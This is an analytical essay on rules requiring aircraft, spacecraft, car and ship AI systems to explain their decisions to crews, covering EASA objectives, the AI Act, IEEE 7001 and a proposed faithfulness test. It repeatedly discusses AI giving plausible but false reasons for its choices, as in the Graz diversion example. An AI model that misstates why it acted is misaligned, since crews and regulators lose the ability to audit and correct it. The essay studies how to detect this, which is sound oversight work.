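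Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 cover explanations for engineers and investigators. The applicant, the company seeking approval, identifies everyone who needs explanations, apart from the end users (EXP-01), and why they need them (EXP-02). The explanations should at least strengthen the link between input and output, help detect remaining bias and support the case that the model has no unintended behaviour. The applicant then documents its methods (EXP-03). EASA's examples include saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the output, and local approximation, which LIME uses.

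Documenting a method doesn't show that it gives the right answer, and LIME often pointed to the wrong measurement in Narayan and Martin's spacecraft tests. EASA calls its list of methods illustrative and expects research to produce better ones.

EXP-04 to EXP-07 may do more for a crew, although EASA wrote them for developers. Under these provisions, the system should indicate the confidence level of its output and monitor whether that level is high enough. It should also check that its output stays within the expected performance and that its inputs stay within the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which engineers have established its performance. A message such as "camera image outside tested conditions" takes two seconds to read and can appear before anything has gone wrong, which gives the crew more time. Such messages are one way to make a network's failures obvious,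 as Bainbridge wanted.

The crew should also receive these results. EXP-18 calls for training and procedures for handling them, and EXP-19 calls for information on unsafe operating conditions early enough for the crew to act. These warnings can miss problems, because a network can be confident and wrong, and an unusual scene can resemble the tested ones by every measure the monitor uses. EXP-08 and EXP-09 require recordings for later analysis.

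### Explanations for pilots

EXP-10 to EXP-17 cover explanations given to the pilot. The applicant first decides which outputs need explaining. Each explanation should be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11), and the pilot should be able to use it to assess whether the decision is appropriate (EXP-12). This standard is demanding and close to what an audit requires. EASA suggests that an explanation might include the goal, the conditions the system took into account, the weight it gave each factor, any trade-off between safety and cost, and the source of its data.

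For example, a diversion aid might display: "Divert to Graz. Nearest hospital with open runway. Salzburg closer, but crosswind 38 knots. Weather from 14:20 report." This takes about 7 seconds to say, which is short enough for most diversions. The last sentence may be the most useful to a pilot checking the advice, because the pilot can ask a controller whether there is a newer report. Most of the explanation describes the airports, and the pilot can verify that part without access to the software.

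Under EXP-13, an applicant should choose the level of detail by considering the task, the situation, and the pilot's expertise and general trust in the system. EASA expects experienced pilots to need less detail than novices, and everyone to need concise explanations when time is short. Those assumptions are reasonable, but EASA also suggests that people who trust the system may accept less detail, while those who don't may want more. Designers who followed this would give the least information to pilots who trust the system too much. In the experiment by Sadler and colleagues, pilots checked fewer recommendations once the planner displayed its estimated chance of success.

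Where the system allows it, pilots should also be able to adjust the level of detail (EXP-14). This is harmless if the software generates the explanation after the decision, but if a language model writes its reasons before it decides, the setting may affect the decision, as the CARE-Drive experiment showed. An applicant with such a model would have to show that the setting doesn't change how the aircraft is flown.

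The applicant also defines when explanations will be available (EXP-15) and enables pilots to request more (EXP-16). EASA distinguishes four times:

- Before the flight, pilots learn in training how the system works, and later use this knowledge to interpret its actions. EASA calls this "latent explainability".
- Before a decision, the system should give information if the action will affect the operation. If software can lower the landing gear, the crew should know first, because the extra drag will change how the aircraft flies.
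- During a decision, the system should explain strategic choices with long-term effects.
- After a decision, it can explain what it did in a time-critical situation, where EASA sees "no need or benefit" in a real-time explanation.

The Interflug and Lion Air flights support EASA's emphasis on training, but training will help less with a neural network, which has no written rules for an instructor to teach.

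EASA's position on time-critical situations is too broad, and it fits poorly with the advice under EXP-13 to give concise explanations when time is short. An emergency can last one second or twenty minutes. EASA is right that a real-time explanation is useless when a car is 100 metres from an obstacle. But the King Air's pilots, also in an emergency, had time for a sentence on why Autoland had engaged and whether it could go around. Since EXP-15 leaves the timing to the applicant, a manufacturer could class a whole flight phase as time-critical and postpone every explanation until after landing.

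For Level 2 systems, EASA adds objectives on how the pilot and the system work together. If procedures require a second person to validate a decision, the system should request a cross-check from the pilot and leave enough time for a veto (HF-04). It should choose a suitable channel, such as a visual message if the pilot is busy listening. In complex situations during normal operations, it should recognise when the pilot's plan is worse than an alternative, propose the alternative with reasons, and accept a refusal (HF-05). EASA is concerned that stressed people fix on one solution and stop considering others. A system that argues well would help with this when it is right, but it could also talk a pilot out of a good plan when it is wrong.

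A false explanation could meet all the requirements so far. "Salzburg closer, but crosswind 38 knots" may be clear, relevant, brief and early, even if the network chose Graz because airlines in its training data usually divert there. Only EXP-17 addresses this, by asking the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA suggests ways to comply with the objectives on clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but not with EXP-17, which is a single sentence. An applicant therefore has little guidance on what evidence of validity EASA would accept.

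### From guidance to law

Issue 02 is not binding, and EASA warns that current technology may not meet some of its objectives. It can still have legal force for a particular product through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design that the existing rules don't adequately cover. EASA says certification projects already apply its first two concept papers this way.

EASA is preparing general rules, and on 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes the notice as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02, so the explainability objectives are likely to shape the final rules. The terms of reference also list the regulations EASA intends to amend, including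 those on airworthiness, air operations and aircrew.

The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them (Levels 1 and 2). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the biggest change is a single framework for all aviation sectors, with systems classified by their authority. Waller's presentation that month, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, showed that EASA was moving overreliance from its ethics objectives to its human-factors objectives. This move is sensible because human-factors specialists can test for overreliance in a simulator.

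The public comment period on the proposal closed in March 2026. AVweb reported on 10 September that EASA still had to respond to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Until both steps are complete, no general European rule will require an aircraft's AI to explain its decisions to the pilots.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers Level 3, "advanced automation", in which the end user may be at a remote site or not present at all. A remote supervisor can't feel the aircraft or look out of its windows, so more of the evidence for an audit has to come through the system being audited.

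### Black boxes and proof of performance

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' associations across Europe, opposes "black-box" cockpit systems, whose reasoning pilots can't follow. The best argument for this position is that EASA's scheme leaves the pilot accountable at Levels 1 and 2, and pilots can't meaningfully be held accountable for a decision if they have to accept or reject the system's output without any way to judge it.

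Those who prefer proof of performance reply that pilots already depend on equipment they can't follow in detail. After Überlingen, regulators told crews to obey TCAS even when a controller contradicted it, and they justified this by how the system works overall, not by its explanation in each case. EASA gives this side some support. It calls explainability "impractical" without the confidence provided by "learning assurance", its term for the evidence that a trained model performs as intended.

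But for the most critical functions, testing alone can't supply the proof. The target for airliners is one catastrophic event in a billion flight hours. To show by experience, with 95% confidence, that they meet it would take about 3 billion hours without such an event, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year. Engineers reach the target for conventional software partly by tracing its behaviour to written requirements, but EASA acknowledges that EASA's assurance process may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough. Supporters of proof of performance therefore need more than test results, such as a runtime monitor with its own proof.

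The pilots' objection is strongest when the crew has a choice. A Level 1B diversion aid leaves the decision to the pilot, who can't tell from its general accuracy whether to follow it on a flight where a passenger is ill and the weather report is old. By contrast, Auto GCAS acts so close to a crash that an explanation wouldn't help the pilot.

### American rules for aircraft and spacecraft

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan, not a rule. The FAA intends to introduce AI gradually, starting where the risk is low, and to treat a model that stays fixed after training differently from one that keeps learning in service. It also wants people to treat AI as a tool and to keep responsibility with humans. The roadmap emphasizes showing that a system is safe, so it is closer to proof of performance than EASA's concept papers are.

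Both regulators already have a relevant rule for large aeroplanes, 25.1302. It is federal law in the United States. In Europe it is part of the certification specifications, which become binding when EASA certifies a design against them. The rule requires equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously where that matters to the crew, and to let them intervene in a way suited to the task. EASA considers it a valid starting point for Level 1 AI. A companion rule, 25.1322, requires alerts to give the crew the information they need to identify an abnormal condition and decide what to do.

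These rules could help more in an emergency than a right to an explanation would. The stall warning on Air France 447, whose aircraft was designed before 25.1302, was unpredictable to the crew. But predictability is difficult to demonstrate for a neural network, because no engineer can list everything it will do. The rule also requires an alert to give only enough information for the crew to respond, not the true cause of a computer's decision.

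NASA's human-rating requirements apply to the spacecraft that carry its crews, though the agency can approve exceptions. The crew must be able to monitor and control the spacecraft where this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe. The spacecraft must detect faults in critical systems, warn of them and provide data on the systems' condition for resolving anomalies. The crew must also be able to override automation manually, unless doing so would cause a catastrophe.

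Unlike a simple right to override, that last condition accounts for vehicles, such as the F-16, that people can't fly without the computers. But someone has to work out beforehand when manual control is safe, and nobody may have done so for a given combination of faults. NASA's requirements would give an astronaut on the way to Mars warnings, readings and a switch. They don't require diagnostic software to justify its diagnosis, so the astronaut would still have to compare the diagnosis with the readings.

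### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider, usually the maker, supplies instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. Where applicable, the instructions also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Users receive most of this information before they use the system. This resembles EASA's latent explainability, but the Act puts the information in a document instead of a training course.

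Article 14 requires that the people assigned to oversee a system be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. A factory machine usually has such a state, but an aircraft in flight or a car in the middle lane of a motorway does not. Article 86 gives a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but it is meant for people affected by a decision on, say, a job or a loan, and applies afterwards.

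Even these duties don't apply directly to most vehicles. Section B of the Act's Annex I lists product laws covering aviation, motor vehicles and marine equipment, and Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in those products from nearly all of the Act. Instead, EU lawmakers have to take Articles 8 to 15 into account when they write new rules for these sectors, which is why EASA wrote NPA 2025-07. Leaving the details to specialists makes sense when a stop button could bring down an aircraft, but it also means that each sector moves at its own pace.

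Recreational boats are an exception. The original Act placed them in Section A, where its requirements apply directly. A learned safety system on a yacht could therefore come under Articles 13 and 14 if the yacht needs an outside safety assessment, while a similar system on a container ship would not.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, keeps this division. It postpones the obligations for high-risk systems and amends both the aviation safety regulation and the AI Act. The AI Act's new Article 2(2) still leaves Section B products outside Articles 13 and 14, but three other changes matter here.

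A new Article 60a lets member states authorise real-world tests of whether AI in Section B products meets Articles 8 to 15. A carmaker could so volunteer to test a system against the transparency and oversight requirements, even though they don't bind it. These tests could produce the first practical evidence of what Article 13 means aboard a vehicle.

The European Commission must specify by August 2027 which requirements it will limit for Section A products because sector law already gives equal or better protection. This could reduce the explanation duties that apply to the yacht.

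The European Union has clarified that AI used only for convenience or for help unrelated to safety doesn't count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This could decide how the law treats software that explains a vehicle's actions. A chatbot that tells taxi passengers why the car has slowed is probably a convenience. But if a supervising driver uses the same messages to decide whether to take over, a false one could cause a crash, so the software should count as a safety component.

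### Automated cars and autonomous ships

The UN regulation on automated driving systems, adopted in June 2026, binds countries that apply it. Its central requirement is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. The manufacturer must also show that it manages safety properly, test the vehicle and report on its performance in service. Regulators receive these explanations before approval or after an incident. The regulation relies largely on proof of performance, which suits a vehicle with no driver, since no one aboard could use an explanation to take control.

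An older UN regulation, No. 157, covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. When the driver has to take over again, the car must issue a clear request, and it normally allows at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop by itself. The regulation doesn't require the car to give a reason, although 10 seconds is enough for about 25 spoken words. "Take over, lane closed ahead" adds only three words to the request and tells the driver where to look. If the request is due to failing sensors, the reason could be even more valuable, because the driver would know not to rely on the display.

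The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has been writing a code for autonomous cargo ships. Its timetable called for a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one in force from January 2032. The drafts set goals for the ship's functions, alerts and remote control centres, and let the builder choose the technical means of meeting them. Every ship must have a human master, who may be ashore but must have the means to intervene. Ships often have minutes to avoid a collision, so a master would have more time than a driver to consider an explanation of a course change. A voluntary code can't oblige a builder to provide one, but the IMO could use the years before 2032 to learn which explanations masters use.

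### How IEEE 7001 grades transparency

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from 2021, grades a system's transparency from 0 (none) to 5, separately for five audiences: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A system can therefore score well for investigators and badly for the person at the controls.

For users, the scale runs roughly as follows:

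| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | Written information on how the system behaves |
| 2 | Interactive training |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if...?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanations that adapt to the user and situation |

A higher level isn't always better for a crew. In an emergency, Level 5's stream of explanations could distract the crew from alarms and radio calls. Level 4 is most useful before an emergency. During the cruise, a pilot could ask what the system would do if cabin pressure fell. If it did fall, the pilot would already have an explanation and could check it against what the system did.

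The standard also comes close to requiring faithfulness. It defines transparency as the transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of an action, and meaningful to the person receiving it. Honesty doesn't quite ensure faithfulness, since a model can state a false reason without anyone intending to mislead. The reference to causes helps more, but a manufacturer can't certify that an explanation is about causes without a method for testing it. The scale also measures the kind of explanation a user gets, not how often it is right.

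### What a test of faithfulness would have to specify

None of these rules is known to set a test for whether an explanation is faithful. EASA's EXP-17 calls for validity and IEEE 7001 for honest information about causes, and both leave the proof to the manufacturer. One reason may be how researchers define explanations. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions, which all describe an explanation as information that helps people understand or interpret something. Understanding arguably requires the information to be true, but a questionnaire measures only whether people feel they understand.

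Leue and colleagues propose making correctness part of the definition. They also allow one system to explain another. Correctness matters more in that case, because the explaining system may have no access to the causes of the other's decisions. They cite an analysis by Walke and colleagues, who found the AI Act's rules too abstract to yield specific measures of explainability.

A workable requirement would start with the removal test. Engineers would apply it to the factors an explanation names and to others it may have left out, both singly and in combination. The requirement would also need a maximum rate of false explanations, which determines how many tests a manufacturer must run. If every test succeeds, the number needed for 95% confidence is:

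| Highest acceptable rate of false explanations | Tests without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The computing is manageable. Covering every combination of ten factors in each of the 2,995 tests would take about 3 million runs, or three and a half days on one processor at Alpamayo-R1's speed of 99 milliseconds per run. Producing realistic altered scenes is much harder, and the tests would cover only the factors that engineers thought to change.

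The regulator would also have to say where the test cases come from. If one recorded decision in 10,000 involves an emergency, a random sample of 2,995 decisions has about a three in four chance of containing no emergencies. A manufacturer could therefore pass with explanations that were faithful only in routine operation. Emergencies need their own sample and maximum rate.

The rules would also set a deadline in seconds for each kind of emergency, and the manufacturer would show in simulator trials with pilots or drivers that its explanations meet it. Some trials should pair wrong advice with a faithful explanation, to test whether people reject the advice more often than they do without the explanation. If they don't, the explanation isn't helping them audit the system, though it may be true. For decisions where no explanation can pass these trials within the deadline, the display should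 show the action and any warning but leave the reason blank. This is better than showing a plausible guess, because the crew will then know to look elsewhere.

Finally, the manufacturer would have to repeat the tests after every change to the model, and after any change to the display that could affect its decisions. None of this requires a new law. EASA could start by writing these tests into a means of compliance for EXP-17.
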